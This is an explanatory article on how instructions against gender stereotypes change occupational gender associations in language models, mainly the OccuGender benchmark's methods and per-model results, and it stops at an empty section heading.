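# How instructions against gender stereotypes affect male-dominated and female-dominated occupations differently in language models

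## How is a link between a job and a gender measured in a language model?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They learn to do this from collections of human writing in which plumbers are mostly "he" and nurses mostly "she", and their output tends to follow the same pattern. Researchers call this occupational gender bias. A common, simple remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt (the text a user gives the model) telling the model to set gender stereotypes aside.

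An occupation counts as male-dominated if labour statistics show that men hold most of its jobs, and as female-dominated if women do. *Testing Occupational Gender Bias in Language Models* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) reported that instructions against gender stereotypes made GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, more likely to describe women in male-dominated occupations, but not more likely to describe men in female-dominated ones. Whether this difference holds for language models in general depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

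### Probabilities, base models and post-training

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write a passage, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to link professors only with male pronouns.

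Questions work the same way. If the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for an answer, "Charles" should get a high probability, and so should "Darwin" once "Charles" is in place. To find out which gender a model links with plumbers, a researcher can therefore stop the text just before a gendered word and read off the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The association between a job and a gender is the probability a model gives to a male, female or neutral word for a person when the text specifies only that person's occupation.

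A base model is trained only to predict text. It continues whatever it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant, called an instruction-tuned model, through post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe the core of this process as further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Current systems go through additional stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three phases of base training followed by separate stages of post-training: supervised finetuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

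The distinction affects how researchers can phrase the question. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared the Olmo 3 base model with three later stages of the same model. They instructed the later stages to write a story about a worker, but gave the base model a first-person description that stopped at the story's opening. Some of any difference between the two kinds of model may therefore come from the wording of the prompts. Telling a base model to avoid stereotypes raises a related problem, because the model has not been trained to follow instructions and processes the sentence as more text to continue.

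### Forty occupations

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, or standard test, called OccuGender. Using the 2021 figures in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, they chose twenty occupations from among those with the highest share of women and twenty from among those with the highest share of men. Some earlier tests relied on paid annotators to say which jobs were stereotypically male or female, but annotators disagree. Labels based on employment figures are at least the same for everyone.

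| Female-dominated | Women | Male-dominated | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| skincare specialist | 98.2% | crane operator | 98.9% |
| kindergarten teacher | 96.8% | vehicle technician | 98.8% |
| childcare worker | 94.6% | electrician | 98.3% |
| secretary | 92.5% | plumber | 97.9% |
| hairstylist | 92.4% | brickmason | 97.8% |
| dental assistant | 92.0% | roofer | 97.1% |
| nurse | 91.3% | carpenter | 96.9% |
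| school psychologist | 90.4% | aircraft mechanic | 96.8% |
| receptionist | 90.0% | machinist | 96.6% |
| vet | 89.8% | construction worker | 95.8% |
| nutritionist | 89.6% | firefighter | 94.9% |
| maid | 88.7% | repair worker | 94.9% |
| therapist | 87.1% | pilot | 94.7% |
| social worker | 86.8% | landscaping worker | 93.8% |
| sewer | 86.5% | electrical engineer | 93.0% |
| paralegal | 84.8% | truck driver | 92.1% |
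| library assistant | 84.2% | mechanical engineer | 90.6% |
| interior designer | 83.8% | computer architect | 88.2% |
| manicurist | 83.0% | taxi driver | 88.0% |
| special education teacher | 82.8% | police officer | 84.2% |

The male-dominated occupations are more skewed than the female-dominated ones. Men hold 94.4% of the jobs in the average male-dominated occupation, while women hold 89.2% in the average female-dominated one. Ten of the male-dominated occupations are more than 95% male, compared with only two female-dominated occupations that are more than 95% female. If a model simply reproduced the workforce, it would show a larger male lead in the male-dominated occupations than female lead in the female-dominated ones, and the workforce shares would be enough to explain the difference.

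Some of the job labels are also less precise than the percentages attached to them. Chen and colleagues replaced very specific job titles with everyday names, and a few of those names were given the figure for a different occupation. The 89.8% for "vet" is the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for veterinary technologists and technicians; veterinarians were 64.2% women. The figure for "nurse" is for licensed practical and vocational nurses, while registered nurses, a much larger group, were 86.7% women. Without context, a model may well process "sewer" as a drain rather than a person who sews. None of these problems moves an occupation between the male-dominated and female-dominated groups, but they make the list a poor guide to small differences between individual jobs.

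### Explicit and implicit questions

The benchmark puts each occupation into a set of templates, which are prompts with a blank for the job. An explicit question tells the model to imagine a person in the job and state that person's gender in one word. Implicit questions don't mention gender but lead the model to choose a pronoun. A typical one asks about a friend who is a plumber and begins the model's reply with "A good friend of mine is a plumber." The next word will very often be a pronoun.

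Chen and colleagues separate the results of explicit and implicit questions because they measure different things. Explicit questions test whether a model's answers openly express a stereotype. Implicit questions test whether the answers rely on the stereotype when the topic appears to be something else. A model might show the stereotype in one case and not the other, much as a person might refuse to say that surgeons are men but still write "he" for a surgeon whose gender they don't know.

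Testers put every occupation into every template to separate the effect of the job from the effect of the wording. Suppose they used "The nurse comforted the patient" only for nurses and "The mechanic kicked the engine" only for mechanics. If the model followed the first sentence with "she" and the second with "he", the cause could be either the job or the action described. When all forty jobs appear in the same templates, averaging each job's results over those templates isolates the effect of the job, a technique known in causal inference as backdoor adjustment. The result still holds only for the templates used, because nobody can average over all possible wordings.

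Crossing jobs with templates doesn't remove a bias that the templates themselves may introduce. Chen and colleagues suspect that a template about a friend may push a model towards women whatever the job, because the model may link women with friendship. The push applies equally to all forty jobs, so it can't create a difference between nurses and mechanics. But it would make the female lead in female-dominated jobs look larger and the male lead in male-dominated jobs look smaller, which would distort any comparison of which group has the stronger association.

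Every template states a job and leaves the model to supply the gender, never the reverse. There are only a few common ways to refer to a man, but many ways to say that he was a soldier (he served, he fought, he was in the military), and a count that missed some of them would be noisy.

### From word probabilities to shares

The benchmark counts three families of words. "Male", "man", "he" and "him" are male; "female", "woman", "she" and "her" are female; and words such as "neutral", "nonbinary", "they" and "them" form a third family, which the OccuGender tables label "diverse". For each family Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities of its words. For the female family the sum is

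$$P_f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{k=1}^{m_i} P\left(c^{(i)}_k \mid x,\, c^{(i)}_{<k}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ female words, and $m_i$ is the number of tokens in that word. The product is there because a longer word may take several tokens, and its probability is that of its first token, times that of the second token given the first, and so on. $P_m$ for male words and $P_d$ for neutral words work identically. A second formula turns the sums into shares:

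$$\tilde{P}_g = \frac{P_g}{P_m + P_f + P_d}, \qquad g \in \{m, f, d\}$$

As an invented example, suppose a model is asked one explicit question about a plumber. It gives "male" a probability of 0.50 and "man" 0.10, so $P_m$ is 0.60. It gives "female" 0.12 and "woman" 0.03, so $P_f$ is 0.15. "Non-binary" takes two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.05 and the second has a probability of 0.80 given the first, so the whole word gets 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Adding 0.01 for "neutral" makes $P_d$ 0.05. The three sums total 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to words that the test ignores. Dividing each sum by 0.80 gives a male share of 75%, a female share of 18.75% and a neutral share of 6.25%. The gap is the male share minus the female share, or 56.25 percentage points. The reported figure for male-dominated jobs is the average of such shares over the templates and the twenty jobs.

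The division makes models comparable, but it hides how often a model declines to name a gender. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that another model answers "neither" with a probability of 0.92 and gives the male words 0.06, the female words 0.015 and the neutral words 0.005. Its shares are the same as before, 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%, although it almost always declines to name a gender. Chen and colleagues noticed that the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, tended to reply "Neither", "Either" or "Any" to explicit questions, so its shares there are calculated from a small part of its probability.

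Other researchers measure the link in text that the model writes. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) counts how often 22 models produce "he", "she" and "they" when they complete neutral prompts about 40 occupations. Gadhia and colleagues had Olmo 3 write whole stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that stated no gender, and used a second language model to classify each main character's gender. On 9,600 stories whose prompts did state a gender, this classifier agreed with the stated gender in 90.5% of cases. Counting pronouns would have worked poorly, because 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. Stories are closer to what people use chatbots for, but they add a classifier's errors to the measurement, which OccuGender's probabilities avoid.

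### What "they" means

OccuGender counts "they", "non-binary" and similar answers as neutral, which makes a neutral answer ambiguous. A model that writes "A good friend of mine is a plumber. They" may be describing a non-binary person. It may equally be using "they" as most English speakers do for a stranger, because the prompt never revealed the friend's gender. Answering "non-binary" to an explicit question is clearer, since it names a gender, but the published share combines it with "neutral". A high neutral share is therefore weak evidence that a model represents non-binary people. In the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* tests, no model used a neopronoun, such as "xe", for any occupation unless asked to.

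The ambiguity affects what counts as a good result. Chen and colleagues decline to name a single unbiased answer. If a study covers all genders, they suggest a high neutral share with the male and female shares about equal. If it covers only men and women, equal male and female shares are enough, whatever the neutral share. Gadhia and colleagues instead compare the model's choices with 2025 US employment figures. A model that made 98% of its electricians men would match the American workforce almost perfectly but would be far from an even split.

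### Two directions of change

A debiasing instruction is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to rely on gender stereotypes. The OccuGender study tried six of varying specificity, including "Please do not think based on gender stereotypes." The researcher asks the same questions with and without the instruction and compares the shares. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt does not change the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), only the context and the network's activity while processing it. Any link between plumbers and men that the model learned in training therefore remains, and the instruction must counteract it in every prompt.

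An instruction can raise the female share of answers about male-dominated jobs, such as plumber or pilot. It can also raise the male share of answers about female-dominated jobs, such as nurse or secretary. These effects should be considered separately, and a smaller gap between the male and female shares does not prove that either occurred. In the invented plumber example, the answers were 75% male, 18.75% female and 6.25% neutral. If an instruction changed these to 50%, 44% and 6%, the gap would fall to 6 points and the female share would more than double. If it changed them to 30%, 19% and 51%, the gap would fall to 11 points because neutral answers such as "they" had replaced male ones, while the female share would barely change. The change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the female to the male probability, would not separate the two cases either, since that ratio rises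 in both.

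## Which links are stronger before any instruction is given?

Without a debiasing instruction, most open models tested on OccuGender link male-dominated jobs with men more strongly than female-dominated jobs with women. The figures come from a later version of the OccuGender paper, *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022), which covers five base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. All ten are small by current standards, with seven to nine billion weights. Each model received 25 explicit and 25 implicit templates for all forty jobs. The table gives the male share of answers for male-dominated jobs ("men") and the female share for female-dominated jobs ("women").

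| Model | Explicit: men | Explicit: women | Implicit: men | Implicit: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.5% | 54.1% | 89.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 91.3% | 73.5% | 81.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 84.4% | 54.4% | 87.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.2% | 85.3% | 80.8% | 86.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 64.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.1% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 81.1% |
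| Gemma-7B | 91.2% | 72.4% | 86.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 100.0% | 84.1% | 94.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.9% | 86.9% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 88.5% | 80.7% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

The male figure is higher for all ten models on explicit questions and for eight of the ten on implicit questions. The exceptions are Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

The difference can be large, as in the base version of Llama-3-8B. On explicit questions about male-dominated jobs, it gave 84.4% male and 14.5% female answers, a gap of about 70 points. For female-dominated jobs, it gave 54.4% female and 44.2% male answers, a gap of about 10 points. In the instruction-tuned version, both links were stronger and the difference between them was smaller, with 96.2% male answers for male-dominated jobs and 85.3% female answers for female-dominated jobs.

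Chen, C R and colleagues misstate two ranges from their own results. They give the male share for male-dominated jobs on explicit questions as 84.4% to 100%, which leaves out the 73.5% for Llama-2-7B. Their range for the female share ends at 85.7%, which leaves out the 86.9% for Gemma-2-9B. Both omissions make the contrast look a little sharper than it is, but they don't change its direction.

Part of the contrast may reflect the real workforce, since the male-dominated jobs on the list are about 5 points more skewed than the female-dominated ones. On implicit questions, the five instruction-tuned models average 83.6% for male-dominated jobs and 78.0% for female-dominated ones, so the workforce could account for nearly all of their gap of about 6 points. It can't account for the 27-point gap in the base models, which average 88.9% and 61.9%. These averages are fairly close to the real share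 of men in male-dominated jobs but far below the real share of women in female-dominated ones.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. The male share for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in male-dominated jobs was 80.8% with 25 implicit templates but 73.3% with five. That change is larger than four of the twenty differences between men and women in the table. Some explicit templates also contain questions about the "typical" worker in a job. The typical roofer is a man and the typical dental assistant is a woman, so a model that only reported each job's majority gender would score 100% for both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

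### Starting from the pronoun

An older experiment seems to point the other way. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Each sentence contained one stereotypically male job, one stereotypically female job and a pronoun that could refer to either. They swapped the jobs and pronouns in 15 sentence patterns to make 60 sentences, and gave each model every sentence three times.

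Kotek and colleagues found that the models they tested were 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They concluded that the models amplified stereotypes about women's occupations, and found no similar effect for men.

This task runs in the opposite direction from OccuGender's: the sentence supplies the gender and the model picks the job. Two jobs also compete for each pronoun. A model may match "she" with the nurse because it links nurses with women, or because it hardly ever links doctors with women. If both jobs are equally likely before the pronoun appears, Bayes' rule gives

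$$\frac{P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{she})}{P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{she})} = \frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{nurse})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{doctor})}$$

If the nurse and the doctor are represented by Llama-3-8B's average explicit answers for their groups of jobs, the odds in favour of the female-dominated job after "she" would be 54.4 to 14.5, or about 3.8 to 1. The odds in favour of the male-dominated job after "he" would be 84.4 to 44.2, or about 1.9 to 1. The odds after "she" are about twice as high, even though this model links male-dominated jobs with men more strongly than it links female-dominated jobs with women.

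If the figures of 6.8 and 3.4 are also odds between the two jobs, they have the same ratio. The models and jobs differ, so the close match is partly luck. But the 2023 result doesn't contradict OccuGender, and a strong male link in male-dominated jobs could have produced it.

### The level and the ranking

Evidence from generated stories is easier to reconcile with OccuGender when the level (how often a model chooses women across all jobs) is considered separately from the ranking (the model's order of jobs from most male to most female).

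The question of which links are stronger turns out to be mostly about the level. Let $M_m$ and $F_m$ be the male and female shares of answers for male-dominated jobs, and $M_f$ and $F_f$ the same shares for female-dominated jobs. The difference between the two gaps is

$$(M_m - F_m) - (F_f - M_f) = (M_m + M_f) - (F_m + F_f)$$

The right-hand side is twice the amount by which the share of male answers exceeds the share of female answers across all forty jobs. So a model has the larger gap in male-dominated jobs exactly when it gives more male than female answers overall. In the table's two exceptions, both on implicit questions, female answers were more common overall. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 49.0% female and 45.7% male answers, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave 42.9% and 41.1%. In the other eighteen cases, male answers were more common overall.

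A model can shift toward women or men in every occupation without changing how the occupations rank by their share of women. Suppose a model makes 10% of plumbers and 90% of nurses women, so that the two links are equally strong. If the odds of a woman are then multiplied by nine in both jobs, half the plumbers and 98.8% of the nurses are women. The link between nurses and women is now much stronger than the link between plumbers and men, but plumbing is still the more male job.

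In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a character with a given job. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 jobs and used software to infer the character's gender from the name. Roughly 65% to more than 80% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, while men did so in only five.

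The ranking remained conventional. Chen, Zhan and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare it with human ratings of how male or female each job seems. Tau is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The ten models scored between 0.46 and 0.74. GPT-4o scored 0.57, which means its ranking put roughly 78% of the pairs in the same order as the human ratings. Every model's ranking was closer to the human ratings than to US employment figures, a pattern that Kotek and colleagues had also found.

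van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, estimated the two quantities separately. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, then fitted a logistic regression that can be written as

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha + \beta\,(w_j - \tilde{w})$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of women among a model's profiles for job $j$, $w_j$ is their share of the real workforce in that job, and $\tilde{w}$ is the workforce share in the median job, about 36%. The intercept $\alpha$ measures the level of women's representation, and the slope $\beta$ measures how sharply a model separates male-dominated from female-dominated jobs. All four models separated them more sharply than the real workforce does, though Gemini did so only slightly.

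The evidence is less settled on whether the models overrepresent women overall. At the median job, women were 7 to 11 percentage points above their workforce share in three models and 8 points below it in Gemini. The combined estimate for all four models at that job is 6 points below workforce share, but van der Linden and colleagues also report that women were modestly overrepresented on average across the occupations.

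In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the profiles and the workforce had opposite gender majorities. In 20 of those, the profiles were mostly of women while the workforce was mostly men. All four models made most chefs women, and Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. But in manual trades, such as truck driving, construction and electrical work, the profiles were even more male than the workforce. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar pattern in Olmo 3, which overrepresented women relative to the workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

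This explains how a model can favour women overall and still link some jobs very strongly with men. OccuGender's male-dominated list consists largely of trades such as plumbing, roofing and truck driving, where the link with men remains strongest. The 106 jobs in the story study include many mixed occupations, where a higher share of women can easily produce a female majority.

Newer models don't seem to link gender and work more weakly than older ones. For *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 models to brainstorm "diverse user profiles" and collected 10,000 from each. They measured how closely gender depended on occupation with Cramér's V, a statistic that is 0 when two traits are unrelated, and rescaled it so that values above 1 count as very high. GPT-4 scored 0.80, GPT-4o 0.94 and GPT-5 1.07, even though the prompt asked for diversity. The smaller GPT-5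 nano scored 0.78, so the trend isn't uniform. The scores don't show which gender a model favours.

### Why the level changes with the task

A model can write mostly about women in one task and mostly about men in another. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for simple children's stories without specifying a job or any other trait. They counted the gendered names and words in each story. About 72% of these were male in GPT-4o's stories, although the same model had written mostly about women when Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked it for stories about workers. Four of the five models used clearly more male than female terms. The fifth, a small DeepSeek model whose stories readers rated lowest, was close to even.

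These experiments differ in whether the prompt names a job and in whether the study classifies the main character or counts everyone in the story. The children's stories show a male default for people in general, but they don't show whether nurses or plumbers are more strongly linked to a gender.

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities in four countries. When asked directly who usually does each job or activity, the five general-purpose models gave answers that averaged 44% male. When asked for scripts and other media about a person doing it, the same models averaged 66% male. For cooks, the figure rose from 16% to 79%. The percentages for direct questions come from converting a five-point scale, so the direction of the change is more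 reliable than its exact size.

The male shift was large when prompts were in Hindi and Yoruba, but small and not statistically significant when prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria were in English. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of *More Women, Same Stereotypes* to their more specific prompts, which named a role, a nationality and often a local language, and to different ways of identifying a character's gender. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying these features one at a time to try to reproduce the female majority.

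A small test of the much older GPT-3.5 also suggests that naming a country can affect which gender the model gives a worker. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 172 of 360 stories about workers had female main characters, slightly fewer than had male ones. Six of the ten civil engineers in the German stories were women, compared with none of the ten in the Indian stories.

Models show less of a female default in other tasks. *ProText* (2026) examined how models handle texts that refer to a person as "they" or use no pronoun. The models added "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors, but for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker" they more often chose masculine pronouns. With images, the male default can override the stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) asked four models to guess the gender of people in ambiguous pictures. They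 called firefighters male every time and hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of cases, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

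## What happened when models were told to set stereotypes aside?

On implicit questions, debiasing instructions nearly always led models to give more female answers for male-dominated jobs, but rarely led them to give more male answers for female-dominated jobs. On explicit questions, the results were less one-sided, and models usually still gave more male than female answers for male-dominated jobs.

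Most of this evidence comes from successive versions of the OccuGender paper. The first, from December 2022, tested instructions on GPT-3. The second, from 2024, reported results for newer open models, and the fourth contains full tables for ten of them. Chen and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in April 2025. They studied instructions because adding a sentence to a prompt is far cheaper than retraining a large model to remove a bias. They describe the instruction tests in the fourth version as preliminary.

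### The six instructions

The fourth version lists six instructions, from the most general to the most specific. The first is quoted here and the others are summarized.

| No. | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Imagine a world with no bias regarding gender." |
| 2 | Don't think in terms of gender stereotypes. |
| 3 | Assume that women, men and non-binary people have equal shares of every occupation. |
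| 4 | Remember that many women and non-binary people do jobs usually linked with men, and that many men and non-binary people do jobs usually linked with women. |
| 5 | Don't rely on stereotypes or assume that people's jobs match their gender. Use the pronouns of all genders equally often. |
| 6 | Assume that all genders have equal shares of every profession, and write about all of them with equal probability when asked about gender. |

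None of the six instructions calls for a one-way shift toward more women or fewer men, but they differ in what would satisfy them. A model that followed instruction 6 exactly would give male, female and neutral answers about a third of the time each, for both plumbers and nurses. Instructions 1 and 2 set no such proportions, and a model could satisfy them by always answering "they". Instruction 4 states only that exceptions are common, so a model could take that into account and still give mostly male answers for plumbers.

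The main text of the fourth version also quotes an instruction that isn't on this list, which begins "When generating a story, keep in mind" and otherwise resembles instruction 4. It is probably left over from an earlier version, so a given number may refer to slightly different wording in different versions of the paper.

### GPT-3

The effect was unusually one-sided in GPT-3. On implicit questions, instruction 4 raised the share of female answers for male-dominated jobs from 6.4% to 47.1%, while the share of male answers for female-dominated jobs fell slightly, from 6.3% to 5.4%. Both groups started with about 6% of answers going against the stereotype, so the difference can't be due to one group having more room to change.

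These figures support Chen and colleagues' one-way conclusion, but the sentence after that conclusion in their paper appears to swap the two groups of jobs and, read literally, contradicts it. The swap looks like a writing error, because the large increase in their results table is in female answers for male-dominated jobs.

For male-dominated jobs, 47.1% of the answers were female, so at most 52.9% were male and any remaining male lead was less than 6 points. For female-dominated jobs, still only about one in twenty answers was male.

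The one-way effect depended on the kind of question. With explicit questions, Instruction 2 raised the share of male answers GPT-3 gave for female-dominated jobs from 12.0% to 34.3%.

The instructions also had a weaker effect after a dialogue, which limits their practical use because people mostly have conversations with chatbots rather than ask single questions.

The instructions changed little in GPT-3's text apart from gender. Other debiasing prompts also seem to do little harm to the quality of a model's answers. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) had GPT-4 rate the fluency and coherence of more than 3,100 responses in each of five runs, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the two most effective prompting methods, scores fell slightly but stayed within half a point of those without debiasing. That margin is fairly loose, but it rules out a collapse in quality.

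### From GPT-3 to open models

In the second version of the paper, instruction 1 pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct past an even split, to 61.3% female answers on implicit questions about male-dominated jobs. This overcorrection does not appear in the fourth version, where the same model under the same instruction number gave 36.8% female, 37.8% male and 25.4% neutral answers.

For the fourth version, Chen and colleagues placed each instruction before five explicit and five implicit templates and used the same ten models they had tested without instructions. The figures below are averages over all ten models. "Women" means the female share of answers for male-dominated jobs, "men" means the male share for female-dominated jobs, and "male lead" is the gap in male-dominated jobs, in percentage points.

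| Instruction | Explicit: women | Explicit: men | Explicit: male lead | Implicit: women | Implicit: men | Implicit: male lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 20% | 85 | 10% | 20% | 72 |
| 1 | 8% | 33% | 74 | 25% | 18% | 30 |
| 2 | 6% | 24% | 81 | 21% | 22% | 46 |
| 3 | 13% | 16% | 62 | 22% | 16% | 22 |
| 4 | 8% | 25% | 79 | 31% | 18% | 16 |
| 5 | 18% | 19% | 37 | 20% | 18% | 18 |
| 6 | 25% | 25% | 27 | 20% | 17% | 14 |

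More specific instructions generally reduced the male lead further, but instruction 2 had a weaker effect than the vaguer instruction 1 on both kinds of question. On explicit questions, only instructions 5 and 6, which were to use all genders equally, brought the average lead below 60 points.

For male-dominated jobs, instruction 4 produced the most female answers on implicit questions, but instruction 6 left a slightly smaller male lead because it moved more answers to neutral. Under instruction 4, the male share fell by 35 points, while the female share rose by 21 and the neutral share by 14. Under instruction 6, the male share fell by 47 points, while the female share rose by 11 and the neutral share by 36.

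These results bear on two independent claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that instructions don't raise the male share of answers for female-dominated jobs, compared with the share before the instruction. The second is that male answers still outnumber female ones for male-dominated jobs after the instruction. GPT-3's implicit answers under instruction 4 fit the first claim well but come close to refuting the second.

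### Men in female-dominated jobs

On implicit questions, the open models mostly showed the same pattern as GPT-3. Across 60 combinations of ten models and six instructions, the female share of answers for male-dominated jobs rose in 57, while the male share for female-dominated jobs rose in only 12. The largest of those 12 increases was 7.5 points, compared with about 40 points for the largest increase in female answers for male-dominated jobs.

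Under instruction 4, Mistral-7B-Instruct's figures were very close to GPT-3's. Its share of female answers for male-dominated jobs rose from 4.9% to 44.9%, while its share of male answers for female-dominated jobs fell from 8.2% to 4.0%.

Seven of the 12 increases in male answers occurred under instruction 2, the plain request not to think in stereotypes. It was also the only instruction that raised the average male share for female-dominated jobs on implicit questions, but only from 20% to 22%. The more detailed instructions, which mention men or all genders, were no better at increasing male answers for these jobs.

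For female-dominated jobs, however, instruction 6 reduced the average female share on implicit questions from 71% to 44%. The male share also fell, from 20% to 17%, while the neutral share rose from 8% to 39%. So the instruction made the models much less likely to call a nurse or secretary "she", but they usually switched to "they" rather than "he". Neutral answers rose by a similar amount for male-dominated jobs, but female answers rose there too, whereas male answers did not rise for female-dominated jobs.

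The increase in female answers for male-dominated jobs disappears when a model gives almost only neutral answers. Under instruction 5, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave neutral answers to implicit questions 97.3% of the time for male-dominated jobs and 94.5% for female-dominated jobs, and the female share for male-dominated jobs fell from 13.8% to 2.5%. Instruction 6 had nearly the same effect on this model. The female share failed to rise in only one other case, where it dropped by 0.2 points in the base version of the same model.

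The results from explicit questions support the first claim much less. The female share for male-dominated jobs rose in 46 of the 60 combinations, and the male share for female-dominated jobs rose in 24. Instructions 3, 5 and 6, which all mention equal shares or equal use, raised the average share of women in male-dominated jobs more than that of men in female-dominated jobs. The other three had the opposite result. Instruction 1 raised the share of men in female-dominated jobs by 12 points and the share of women in male-dominated jobs by 2.

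Two models, Gemma-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, account for most of the increase in men under instructions 1, 2 and 4. In the other eight models, those instructions changed little on average. Explicit questions therefore seem to have no consistent direction of effect across models and wordings, and they do not reverse the one-way effect in general.

### The male lead in male-dominated jobs

Chen and colleagues write in the fourth version that the gap between male and female answers for male-dominated jobs "remains large". This comes directly after a sentence about Gemma-2-9B, so it may refer only to that model, in which male answers to implicit questions never led female answers by less than 40 points. If it refers to all ten models, it is accurate for explicit questions under most instructions but less accurate for implicit questions.

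On explicit questions, male answers still outnumbered female ones for male-dominated jobs in 58 of the 60 combinations. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, under instructions 5 and 6. Some of the 58 leads were small because most answers had become neutral. For example, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave 6.9% male, 1.1% female and 92.0% neutral answers under instruction 5.

On implicit questions, base models still gave more male than female answers in all 30 combinations, although the gap in one was under half a point. Instruction-tuned models did so in only 14 of 30. Under instruction 4, base models averaged 61% male and 24% female answers for male-dominated jobs, while instruction-tuned models averaged 33% male and 37% female.

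Post-training didn't have this effect in every model family. Llama-2-7B-Instruct still gave more male than female answers under all six instructions. For male-dominated jobs, its share of female answers never rose above 14.7%, because most of the male answers it lost became neutral.

The difference between explicit and implicit questions is especially large in Gemma-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of its answers that were male for each group of jobs.

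| Instruction | Explicit: male-dominated | Explicit: female-dominated | Implicit: male-dominated | Implicit: female-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 20.5% | 90.4% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 83.5% | 25.8% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 13.7% | 77.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 17.5% | 37.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 48.5% | 28.4% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17.6% | 48.4% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 42.8% | 25.1% | 1.9% |

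When the question asked for the worker's gender, no instruction brought the male share for male-dominated jobs below 98.5%. When the question only led the model to choose a pronoun, instruction 1 cut that share from 90.4% to 25.8%, while 32.9% of answers were female and 41.3% were neutral. Testing this model only with questions that asked for gender would have suggested that instructions could hardly change its answers about male-dominated jobs.

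The answers for female-dominated jobs are just as inconsistent. On explicit questions, instruction 1, which asked the model to imagine a world without gender bias, turned a large female majority into 83.5% male answers. The model gave male answers for nearly everyone. This result supports the second claim, because male-dominated jobs kept their male lead, but it strongly contradicts the first. On implicit questions under the same instruction, the model gave almost no male answers for female-dominated jobs, and male-dominated jobs lost their male lead.

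Some instructions strengthened the association they were meant to weaken. On explicit questions, the male share for male-dominated jobs rose in 12 of the 60 combinations, nine of them in base models. In the base version of Gemma-7B, instruction 1 raised the share from 91.0% to 98.9%. On implicit questions, the male share for male-dominated jobs fell in all 60 combinations. With the same model and instruction, it fell from 84.0% to 68.2%.

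Female-dominated jobs also usually kept their original majority of female answers. On explicit questions, female answers still outnumbered male ones for these jobs in 58 of 60 combinations, the same number in which the male lead survived for male-dominated jobs. On implicit questions, the female lead survived in all 60 combinations and the male lead in 44. The results for the open models therefore give little support to the idea that male-dominated jobs are generally harder to change. On implicit questions, female-dominated jobs seem harder to change, judging by whether the original majority survived.

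### Wording, scale and age

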